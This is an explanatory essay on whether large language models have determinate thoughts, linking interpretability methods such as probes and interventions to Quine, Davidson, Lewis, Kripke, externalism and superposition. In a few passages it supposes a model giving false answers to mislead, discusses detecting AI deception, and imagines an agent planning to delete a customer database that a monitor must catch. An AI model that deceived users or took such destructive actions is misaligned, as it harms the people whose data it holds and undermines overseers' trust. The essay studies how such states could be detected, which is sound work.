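# Whether large neural networks have determinate thoughts that could be verified

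## What would it mean for a network to have a determinate thought?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these models, and they often describe their findings in terms of thought, saying that the model knew the answer, planned the rhyme, or believed the user. Such a description can be right or wrong only if there is something definite for it to describe. A thought is *determinate* when it has one correct description at the relevant level of detail. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether large networks have determinate thoughts, and some philosophers doubt that people do.

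In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The team worked at Anthropic, which built the model, and had access to every number it computed in producing that answer. Two researchers with all of those numbers could still disagree about what the model did. One might say that it worked out the answer in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The other might say that "Dallas" and "capital" together brought up "Austin" without the intermediate step, much as "salt and" brings up "pepper".

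Lindsey and colleagues found support for both. They identified patterns inside the model that respond to Texas and replaced them with the patterns for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step did affect its answer. But the model also used a shortcut in parallel. The two researchers could accept both findings and still disagree about whether the model judged that Dallas is in Texas or whether Texas merely came up in its processing.

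### From text to activations

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain what the numbers inside a language model are. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then recomputes each token's list, using its current list and the lists of the tokens before it. So the list for "plays" can draw on what the previous layer computed for "Mike", "Trout" and "plays", but not on the later tokens "for" and "the". After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It picks one, perhaps "Angels", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

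The numbers that a network computes at one layer for a piece of text are its *activations* at that layer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models has 36 layers, 2,880 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Counting one list of 2,880 numbers per layer, the model has 103,680 activations for each token and about a million for a ten-token sentence. It also has 116.8 billion *weights*, the settings that determine how each layer turns one list into the next. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same across conversations, whereas activations exist only while the model is processing a text.

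Nobody can read a million numbers by eye, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. Suppose the information is whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann describe feeding a model statements with known answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They take the activation at the end of each statement, because only there has the model received the whole of it. In its simplest form the probe computes

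p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The probe never sees the words.

A probe that scores well shows that a network's activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see how the output changes, as in the swap of Texas for California. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses an experiment on the board game Othello to show how the two methods fit together. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read the state of the board from its activations, including whether a black tile lay on square e4. When they altered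 the activations so that the probe read a white tile there, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The intervention showed that the network's moves depended on the activations that the probe had found to correlate with the board.

### What kind of thing a thought is

A thought, in the sense that matters here, requires more than a pattern for Texas. Philosophers call beliefs, hopes and intentions *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude to a claim that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else might fear that it does.

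Leaving out any part of the formula can be a serious mistake. Chalmers points out that if an inspector finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, since a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. To apply this vocabulary to machines, Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that require no consciousness and perhaps no mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. One can therefore ask whether such attitudes are determinate without first deciding whether the system has an inner life.

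Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. While you are asleep, you still have a *standing* belief that Paris is the capital of France, which becomes active when somebody asks you about it. Chalmers places active attitudes in a network's activations and standing ones in its weights. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would immediately agree with, such as that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. A person has endlessly many of these, so a complete list of anyone's beliefs is probably impossible.

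An experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers also discusses, shows what changing a standing belief might look like. They found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J that played a large part in completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted its weights to favour "Rome". The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This looks like a new belief stored in the weights, because the model applied it in a situation the editors had not trained it on. But the edit worked in only one direction, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". It is therefore hard to say whether the model believed that the tower was in Rome.

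Some models also give different verdicts when the wording of a question changes. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable standing belief on the matter. Each judgement could still be determinate while it lasts.

### Four situations that look alike

When two people disagree about what a network thinks, there may be a fact they can find. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models the details of 500 patients and asked about each patient in 16 ways. For example, they asked for the probability of chronic kidney disease, a decision about testing and a bet at stated odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease, and used it to predict the other answers. On this task and two others, the predictions for highly capable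 models ranked the real answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder leave open what belief fundamentally is. But if having a belief means acting as the belief would predict, a respectable view in philosophy, then the strong models had beliefs about these patients and a handful of questions was enough to find them.

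There may instead be a fact that nobody can find. Suppose a company retires a chatbot and deletes its weights, keeping only the transcripts. A Texas pattern either was or wasn't active when that chatbot once answered "Austin", but nobody can now find out which. Even complete records might not be enough. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, and Chalmers notes that if a system's attitudes sometimes depended on whether a program stops, they could be definite and still impossible to determine for an inspector who had all the code.

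More often, the available evidence is not enough to decide between competing descriptions, though further facts might be. This is called *underdetermination*. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare language models with animals. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the wants and the beliefs. A false answer might come from a mistaken belief, or from a true belief and an aim to mislead, and the observer cannot tell which from the answer alone.

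*Indeterminacy* is worse than underdetermination because all the facts together, including those nobody has gathered, leave two or more conflicting descriptions equally correct. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (2022) explains that, for followers of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, facts make an underdetermined claim true or false, "whether knowable or not", but no facts do this for an indeterminate claim.

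The stock example is a frog that snaps at flies. An observer might credit it with the concept *fly*, but *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that its behaviour fits the concept *small, dark, flying thing* equally well. The two descriptions conflict when the frog snaps at a black pellet flicked past it, which is a mistake if its concept is *fly* but not if its concept is *small, dark, flying thing*.

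The frog is a case of indeterminacy only if nothing else could break the tie. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a related puzzle of Fodor's, about an internal state that dogs normally trigger and that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers too. Correlation alone does not settle whether the state stands for a dog, a horse or something else, so an inspector who has every number, and knows what each one correlates with, may still not know what any of them is about. Landau and Keren think that the state's function could help, meaning what the rest of the system does with it and how learning shaped it for that use. If function settles the question, the content was only underdetermined by the facts the inspector had looked at. If a tie remains and nothing else breaks it, the content is indeterminate. Quine held that even the correct translation of a human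 sentence is indeterminate in this way, with "no fact of the matter", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*.

Sometimes there is no thought at all. A program that prints words at random will occasionally follow the Dallas prompt with "Austin", plainly without having Texas in mind. A harder example, which Smith and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Ned Block, is a giant lookup table that stores a language model's replies to a long list of questions. Its replies to those questions are as good as the model's, but nothing resembling a Texas step comes between question and reply. Many people would say that the table thinks nothing, though this is harder to say for anyone who takes belief to be a pattern in behaviour. Eliminativists, who hold that beliefs do not exist, would say that the table, the language model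 and its users all lack them.

A thought is indeterminate only if incompatible descriptions of it are equally correct. A hidden fact does not make it indeterminate, because one description is still correct even if nobody has it. Where there is no thought, the one correct description is that there is none. More data can reveal a hidden fact but cannot decide between descriptions that would fit all the data equally well. A stalemate between researchers therefore proves little about indeterminacy by itself. In the Dallas case, the descriptions of the two routes to "Austin" are compatible, since the model used both. It remains open whether its Texas step amounted to a judgement.

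### How much detail is settled

A thought can be determinate at one level of detail and not at a finer one. Smith and colleagues give the example of getting to the office, realising that you have forgotten your keycard, and saying that you left it at home. You clearly believe that it is at home and not on the train, but it is less clear whether you believe that it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket. Smith and colleagues suspect that there may be no truth about exactly which proposition you believe at that level of detail.

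The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another case, Robert Stalnaker's example of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" well before she understands it. On his view, she can rule out some of the possibilities that the sentence excludes but not all of them. She might rule out that her father drives a bus, for example, but not yet that he is a nurse. The best answer to whether she believes he is a doctor is "sort of". That answer doesn't describe her confidence, because she may be entirely sure of whatever she does believe.

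The same goes for a network that is processing a sentence about Paris. Suppose a probe reads *Paris* from the activations, and replacing that pattern with the one for Lyon changes the output to match. That would be good evidence that the activations are about a city, and even about which city. Whether the network believes that Paris is large is a further question. There may be no fact about whether "Paris" includes the suburbs, whether "large" means large for France or for the world, or whether the network believes the claim or only supposes it for the sake of the sentence. The activations could still be about a city even if none of this is settled. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder's sixteen answers might establish that a model thinks a patient is probably ill without favoring a probability of 0.71 over 0.72. Anyone who wants to keep a running record of a system's attitudes, which Chalmers calls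 thought logging, therefore has to pick a level of detail for each entry.

Three features of large networks give people reason to doubt that the networks' thoughts are determinate at the levels they care about. First, a network usually spreads a representation over many units, so no single number stands for Texas, and there may be more than one good way to divide the activations into meaningful parts. Second, several different descriptions of the steps in a computation can all be correct. Third, the same weights can produce many characters, such as a geography teacher who says the capital of Texas is Austin and a Houstonian who insists it is Houston, and it is not obvious whose belief an inspector would be reading.

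## Why do some philosophers deny that there is a fact about what anyone thinks?

Philosophers doubted whether people have determinate thoughts decades before anyone could inspect the inside of a language model. The best-known argument is in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a people no outsider has met before, with no interpreter or dictionary, a task he called *radical translation*.

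A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. She first has to find out which of his words means yes, and Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him and see which word he usually answers with. After enough trials, she has a good idea of which sights would prompt him to agree to "Gavagai?" and which to disagree. Quine called these two sets of sights together the sentence's *stimulus meaning*. He accepted that the linguist has translated the sentence correctly if the English sentence "There's a rabbit" has roughly the same stimulus meaning.

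Quine argued that the word *gavagai* could apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so the speaker would agree to "Gavagai?" in the same situations whichever of these he had in mind. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

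The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, he seems to mean whole rabbits. But she can only ask the question if she has already translated "is the same as", and perhaps the phrase she used means "is part of the same rabbit as". In that case, his answer is also consistent with "gavagai" meaning a rabbit part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over this test, in which Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to devise questions that would rule out the odd translations, and Christopher Hookway replied that a translator can always save them with another adjustment elsewhere in the translation.

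### Shuffling what words refer to

Rabbits and their parts are at least in the same place, but a more general version of the argument works with unrelated things. Suppose the world contains only three cities, and an interpreter shifts the reference of every name by one, so that "Austin" refers to Paris, "Paris" to Lyon and "Lyon" to Austin. The interpreter then shifts the predicates in the same way.

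| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | Austin | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Lyon |
| "Lyon" | Lyon | Austin |
| "is in Texas" | applies to Austin | applies to Paris |
| "is in France" | applies to Paris and Lyon | applies to Lyon and Austin |

"Austin is in Texas" is true on the ordinary reading because "is in Texas" applies to Austin. It is also true on the shuffled reading, where "Austin" refers to Paris and "is in Texas" applies to Paris. "Lyon is in Texas" is false on the ordinary reading and also on the shuffled one, where "Lyon" refers to Austin and "is in Texas" applies only to Paris.

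This works for any number of objects. Let π be a shuffle that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out. If a name refers to the object o, and a predicate applies to the objects in the set S, then

o ∈ S if and only if π(o) ∈ π[S]

where π[S] is the set of objects to which π sends the members of S. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not" and "and". "Everything is F" keeps its truth value too, because S contains every object exactly when π[S] does. Quine called functions like π proxy functions, and Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes reinterpretation of this kind as his favourite argument that there is no fact about what words refer to.

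Quine's student Donald Davidson used a version of this indeterminacy in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as on the ordinary reading. Davidson compared choosing a reading to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. You have to pick a scale and stick to it, but the temperature is real. This sort of indeterminacy doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know the conditions under which a belief would be true.

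### No fact, or a fact out of reach?

Quine's wider argument is more threatening because it concerns whole sentences, including ones that nothing a speaker happens to see would lead them to accept or reject. "Neutrinos lack mass" is one of his examples. To translate such sentences, the linguist has to divide speech into words, guess an English equivalent for each, and work out the rest by rule. Quine argued that two linguists could start from different guesses and produce complete translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. For some sentences, one manual might even give a true English sentence and the other a false one.

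Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, points out that this is awkward for ordinary ideas about belief. If a speaker sincerely agrees to one of these sentences, we would normally say he believes what it means. But his belief would then be true according to one translation manual and false according to the other.

Quine never produced such a pair of manuals. He explained that someone would have to work out the whole translation twice, and that nobody does this for a known language. The claim that rival manuals exist therefore rests on his view that the observable sentences do little to constrain the others.

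The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, including physics, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation is different. A complete physical theory of the world would settle whether there is a table in the room, but two translators who both accepted that theory, and agreed about every particle in the speaker's body, could still use rival translation manuals. Quine was a physicalist, who held that the physical facts fix whatever other facts there are. If they don't fix the translation, then "there isn't anything there to be found", as Bostrom puts it in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*. Taylor (2016), in *Quine on matters of fact*, reads Quine as holding that there is no fact about which of two theories of translation is correct exactly when the theories are physically equivalent.

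The weak point in the argument is the claim that the physical facts leave open the choice between translations. Quine's evidence was that speakers' dispositions to speak leave it open, but those are only a small part of the physical facts about people. Robert Kirk similarly objected that the argument works only if the matches between observation sentences are already all the facts about translation, which is what Quine was supposed to prove. Later philosophers let the interpreter use more than speakers' dispositions to speak.

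### Karl, emeralds and noisy patterns

Davidson's interpreter may know which sentences a speaker holds true and when, for example that she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her. What people say depends on what their words mean and on what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both at once. To start, he assumes that she is rational and thinks much as he does, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity.

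Two interpretations can still fit equally well. Suppose she calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter could say that she rightly believes emeralds are green and uses "blue" to mean green, or that she uses "blue" as everyone else does and wrongly believes emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that nothing would decide between these interpretations, though he didn't conclude, as Quine did, that there are no facts about meaning. His comparison with temperature scales is less reassuring here, because the two interpretations disagree about whether she is mistaken about emeralds.

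David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with an imaginary man called Karl. Lewis's interpreter isn't restricted to behaviour. She knows every physical fact about Karl, including everything in his brain, and has to work out from these what he believes, wants and means. Lewis set six conditions on the answer. It should credit Karl with

- the beliefs and desires that someone with his life ought to have;
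- beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does;
- a general willingness to say only what he thinks is true;
- a language whose meanings follow from a limited set of simple rules;
- attitudes that show up in his behaviour; and
- the same attitudes whatever language the interpreter writes in.

An *acceptable interpretation* fits all the facts and meets standards such as these. Lewis expected there to be more than one. He thought, for instance, that *gavagai* could be interpreted as referring either to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. But he denied that two acceptable interpretations could differ radically over what Karl believes and wants. If someone found such a pair, he said, it would only prove that the list of conditions was incomplete.

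This reply is fairly reasonable in Karl's case, because most of us are more confident that people have definite beliefs than that any list of conditions is complete. We aren't entitled to the same confidence about a neural network. If two radically different interpretations of a network met all six conditions, a condition might be missing, or there might be no fact about what the network believes.

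Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if observers can usefully predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argued that the patterns these observers pick out are really there in the behaviour, as a picture is there on a badly tuned television. But the patterns are noisy, so observers can disagree about them. One user might predict a chatbot by assuming that it wants to please people, and another by assuming that it wants to avoid arguments. Their predictions sometimes differ, but each user is right nine times out of ten and treats the failures as noise. For Dennett, there need be no deeper fact about which of them has found what the chatbot really wants, so both can be right. He later allowed that one interpretation sometimes proves much better in the end, but added, "don't count on it".

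Saul Kripke found a similar problem in arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he asks you to imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything you have calculated so far fits both functions. You could test a network on 68 + 57, but every network has some limit beyond which the numbers are too long and its answers go wrong. You could describe the network as adding but making mistakes beyond that limit, or as flawlessly computing an odd function that differs from addition there. Both descriptions give the same output for every input, but they differ over which outputs are mistakes. Kripke's sceptic denies that any fact about a person or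 machine determines which outputs are mistakes.

### What access to the weights adds

Chalmers sorts these projects by what they let the interpreter use. Quine, Davidson and Dennett start from behaviour, and Lewis starts from all the physical facts. Work on AI has added a version that tries to work out a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from computational facts. For a network, these are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that nobody could really work out Karl's attitudes from the physical facts, because nobody has that much information about a human brain. But researchers who have a network's weights have nearly all of the computational facts about it.

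Davidson's restriction to behaviour need not apply to neural networks, because an inspector who has the weights can detect differences in wiring that don't show up in behaviour. Quine remarked that different neural wiring can produce identical speech, so an observer who only heard the speech could never tell the wirings apart.

It is less clear whether this answers Quine. He set aside what happens inside a speaker's head because he thought a linguist wants to know the usage a community shares and should ignore each person's "idiosyncratic neural routings". That makes sense for a linguist, but an inspector who wants to know whether a particular model treats a statement as true or only talks as if it were true needs the details that Quine ignored. Quine also accepted, in a passage from *Pursuit of Truth* that Pagin (1995) quotes, that his thesis follows from his behaviourism about language.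 Someone who isn't a behaviourist can reject that argument for the thesis.

Quine considered the objection that the answer is in the brain. Perhaps a bilingual's nerves link each sentence in one language to a sentence in the other. Quine was willing to grant this, but he answered that another bilingual could have different links and still speak both languages in the same way as the first.

If an inspector finds nearly the same activations in a model for the French "lapin" as for the English "rabbit", she has learned that this model treats the two words alike, which Quine's linguist could not have learned by listening. But she still can't tell whether both words apply to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. She also can't use the weights to rule out the shuffled cities, because the shuffle changes which things in the world the activations stand for without changing any number inside the network.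 To rule it out, she needs some account of how the numbers connect to the world.

### Fixing content by information or by use

Philosophers have proposed many such accounts. Chalmers finds that most of them rely on what information a state carries, how a system uses it, or both.

According to information theories of representation, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Some neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a certain angle in front of the eye, so on this view they represent edges at that angle. Some versions define the right conditions by the present environment, and others by the environment in which the system evolved or learned. Probes of neural networks also rely on correlation.

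This is enough to deal with the shuffled cities, at least for a system with a camera. A state that becomes active when the camera faces Rome, but not when it faces the countryside 100 miles to the south, carries information about Rome. Hilary Putnam thought that this kind of reply achieves nothing, because "carries information about" is only another phrase that somebody could reinterpret. Lewis replied that the theory requires the connection between Rome and the state to hold, however anyone interprets the phrase. This seems right, and it leaves little reason to accept the wilder shuffles.

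Information doesn't help with *gavagai*, however, because whatever correlates with rabbits correlates equally well with undetached rabbit parts. It also works poorly for abstract ideas, since an edge can trigger a neuron but it is hard to say how addition or democracy could. And it only partly answers Kripke. If only the training conditions count, then a network that learned from correct sums makes a mistake when it gets a longer one wrong. But its training contained a finite number of sums, and all of them fit some version of quus.

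On a use theory, a state's content depends on its effects. A system represents something if the state leads to further processing and behaviour directed at that thing, and it wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Intervening on a state tests how the system uses it. Use theories account better for addition, because a system can use a state to add even if addition never triggers anything. But Chalmers notes that they often leave many indeterminacies. One reason is that beliefs and desires produce behaviour together, so an interpreter can attribute a different belief and still explain the same behaviour by adjusting the desire, or vice versa. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want some shade.

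That tie is easy to break by waiting for a day of heavy cloud and seeing whether she takes the umbrella, so it was only a case of underdetermination. The same is often true of a chatbot's false answer, which may come from a mistake or from an aim to mislead. If the two explanations predict different behaviour or different internal steps in some situation, an inspector can try to create that situation. Interpretations that agree about every possible situation are harder to choose between, though for most practical purposes the choice also matters less.

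Some philosophers combine the two kinds of theory. Chalmers, for example, gives information the main role in perception and use the main role in thought. That division is hard to apply to a language model that perceives only text. The Othello network, which learned from lists of moves and never saw a board, is a small example of the difficulty. Both kinds of theory suggest that it represented the black tile on e4. But there is a black tile on e4 exactly when the list of moves so far belongs to a certain class of lists. One could therefore say that the network represented a fact about the list and did not represent a board. In ordinary play, neither information nor use distinguishes these descriptions, because the two facts always occur together.

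Chalmers calls it tricky to say whether language models' attitudes concern words or the world. He thinks the models can at least represent the structure of the world. He also suggests that a model may inherit the meanings of its words from the people whose language it uses, much as you can talk about a physicist you have only read about.

### Content outside the network

If content depends on connections with the world, then some of what determines it lies outside the system. Putnam made this point in 1975 with a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ. Suppose that a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth are alike on the inside, and both say that there is water in the ocean. The woman's belief is still about H₂O, while her double's is about XYZ. *Externalism* is the view that what a thought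 is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings.

Suppose that a company on each planet trains a network on that planet's writing, and that the two collections of text match letter for letter. The networks could have the same weights and compute the same activations for every prompt. An inspector who had all of these numbers and nothing else could not tell whether the pattern for "water" was about H₂O or XYZ. Each network's thought still has a definite subject, so this is not a case of indeterminacy, but the fact that decides the subject lies outside the weights and activations.

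An engineer might connect one copy of a model to a database of real customers and another copy to a test database with identical contents. Both copies receive the same instructions and form the same plan to delete the customer table. Their activations match, but only one plan threatens real customers' records. Someone who could read the activations perfectly would find the plan, but would still have to check which database that copy was connected to in order to know whether real records were at risk.

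Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can deal with this by taking facts about the environment into account, as the person who checks the cable does, or by sticking to *narrow content*, the part of a thought's content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. For the woman and her double, the narrow content of "water" might be something like "the clear liquid around here", which fits both their thoughts. For the two copies of the model, it might be "the table that this tool opens". A monitor that needs to stop a deletion could act on that without knowing which table it was. But not everyone accepts that thoughts have narrow content. Words like "clear" and "liquid" also refer to things in the world, so an externalist can ask what fixes their reference too.

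### Should the most natural interpretation win?

Most people's first reaction to undetached rabbit parts is that nobody would have a word for such a thing. Lewis developed that reaction into a theory, using Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", a word that applies to green things until some future date and to blue things after it. Everything anyone has so far called "green" fits the hypothesis that "green" means grue. Lewis held that the world has real divisions in it, and that green things share something that grue things don't. When several interpretations fit a speaker's usage equally well, he thought, the correct one assigns the more natural meanings. The same principle would favour rabbits over rabbit parts, and presumably plus over quus.

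Quine knew that linguists, faced with a short word and a long one, will translate the short one as "rabbit" and the long one as "rabbit part". He did not object to this as a working rule, but he warned against mistaking it for a law of how speakers behave. He and Lewis could therefore agree on every translation and still disagree about whether naturalness makes a translation correct or just sensible to use.

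Naturalness is also less useful the stranger the system is. A translator thought up all the rival meanings for *gavagai*, and the natural one stands out among them. A network learns whatever groupings help it to predict text, and some of these may not match anything that people have a word for. Suppose that one pattern responds to apologies, weather warnings and the last paragraphs of rejection letters. "Bad news" would be a natural label, but it would be wrong if the pattern stayed inactive for reports of a death. An inspector can use Lewis's principle to choose between interpretations that fit equally well, but first has to find one that fits.

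### The same doubts about people

These arguments were originally about people, and many critics think that this is what is wrong with them. Quine said that a perverse and ingenious interpreter could credit a neighbour with unimagined views and still fit everything the neighbour would ever say. The same goes for your own words. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all found this unacceptable, because people know whether they are talking about rabbits or rabbit parts, so if Quine's argument implies otherwise, something in it must be false. George, in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, defends Quine against the charge of paradox but thinks the defence leads to another problem that Quine cannot solve.

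If the critics are right, what follows for networks depends on which part of the argument is false. If the physical facts about people settle what they mean, then the computational facts about a network, along with its surroundings, might settle what it thinks. But the critics appeal to the knowledge people have of their own minds from the inside. If that knowledge settles what people mean, the thoughts of a network without it could still be as indeterminate as Quine thought everyone's were.

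If Quine is right, there is no fact about whether your neighbour means rabbits or rabbit parts by "rabbit". But Quine never said that translation was impossible, and people still translate novels, keep promises and convict each other of fraud on the basis of what somebody meant or believed. An inspector who could know a network's thoughts as well as a jury can know a defendant's would have achieved a great deal, and it would be odd to require her to refute Quine first.

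Quine pointed out that we can nearly always take our neighbours' words to mean what they would mean if we said them ourselves. This works partly because our neighbours learned the words as we did, among the same sorts of things and with similar brains. A language model also produces "rabbit" in the right places, but enough training on human text would lead it to do so even if its internal processes were nothing like ours.

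## Does a representation spread over thousands of units have a definite content?

In a trained network, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, and each thing affects many units. Researchers call this a *distributed representation*. If thousands of units each change a little when Texas comes up, it isn't obvious that they contain a definite representation of Texas.

Philosophers were already debating this question about networks of about twenty units. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of distributed network, people have no beliefs. They didn't say whether memory works that way.

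Their argument starts from the ordinary idea that beliefs are separate things. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also affect what a person thinks or does while another has no effect. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have spent the night at the hotel and come back on the morning train, and Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau may have relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which he used.

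Ramsey and his co-authors then trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. But each answer depended on many weights and hidden units, and each weight contributed to many answers, so no part of the network held only "Dogs have fur". They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout the network, and no particular difference stood for the extra statement.

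Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether Network A used its information about dogs' fur on a given occasion. If our memories work the same way, there is no fact about what Clouseau relied on. Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

Some critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", for example, its hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. The reply was that people keep their beliefs for years, while this pattern disappears as soon as the network gets a different input. That is a good reply about standing beliefs, but it doesn't rule out that the pattern is what the network is judging at the moment, because an active judgement is supposed to come and go.

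Ramsey and colleagues also admitted that Network A might store its statements separately in some way nobody had noticed. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence without changing the others. They wrote that discovering such hidden storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find it.

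### Separate roles in shared units

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, replied that the argument relies on the false assumption that when the units and weights behind one representation are active, every other representation in the same units and weights is active too. They built a model as a counterexample, but two units are enough to show how the assumption can fail.

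Suppose that a network processes weather reports and has three features, each of which is a direction in the plane:

- rain = (1, 0)
- wind = (−0.5, 0.87)
- cold = (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions are 120 degrees apart, and 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. Suppose a later part of the network multiplies the first number by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, adds the results, and replaces any negative sum with zero. For wind, the sum is 1. For rain and for cold, it is −0.5, which becomes zero. This part of the network therefore responds only to wind, although all three features use the same two units.

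The example has more features than dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Features in superposition can interfere with each other. If a report mentions both rain and wind, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the wind detector gets 0.5 instead of the 1 it gets for wind alone. The interference is usually tolerable in a large network, because few features are active at once and there are far more dimensions. A list of a thousand numbers allows only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

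Clouseau's question can have an answer in a network whose representations are spread over thousands of units. Two directions in the same thousand units could represent the hotel and the train. A researcher could then remove the hotel direction and see whether the network still concluded that the butler was lying. The swap of Texas for California was a test of this kind.

A defender of the 1990 argument could say that a direction isn't truly distributed if a later part of the network can isolate it. That may be right, but then very few large networks may be distributed in the sense the argument needs, and nobody can tell which ones are just from seeing that many units are involved. The argument is still stronger for standing beliefs, since even the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked only from the tower to the city, not from the city to the tower.

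Another reply doesn't depend on finding anything separate inside the network. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) argues that a theory of the brain could leave out beliefs without showing that people have none. She points out that quantum physics also leaves out ordinary middle-sized objects, and nobody infers that there are no tables or chairs.

### Two dictionaries for the same weather

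So far, the three weather features have been given in advance. Someone inspecting a real network has only the activations and must find a *dictionary*, a list of directions that can be added together, a few at a time, to produce each activation.

In one inspector's dictionary, the activation (0.5, 0.87) is rain plus wind. Another inspector's dictionary might have (0.5, 0.87) as a single direction, "storm", along with "sleet" at (0.5, −0.87) and "blizzard" at (−1, 0). Both inspectors can account for every activation that either of them sees.

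| Activation | Rain dictionary | Storm dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | rain | storm + sleet |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | wind | storm + blizzard |
| (−0.5, −0.87) | cold | sleet + blizzard |
| (0.5, 0.87) | rain + wind | storm |
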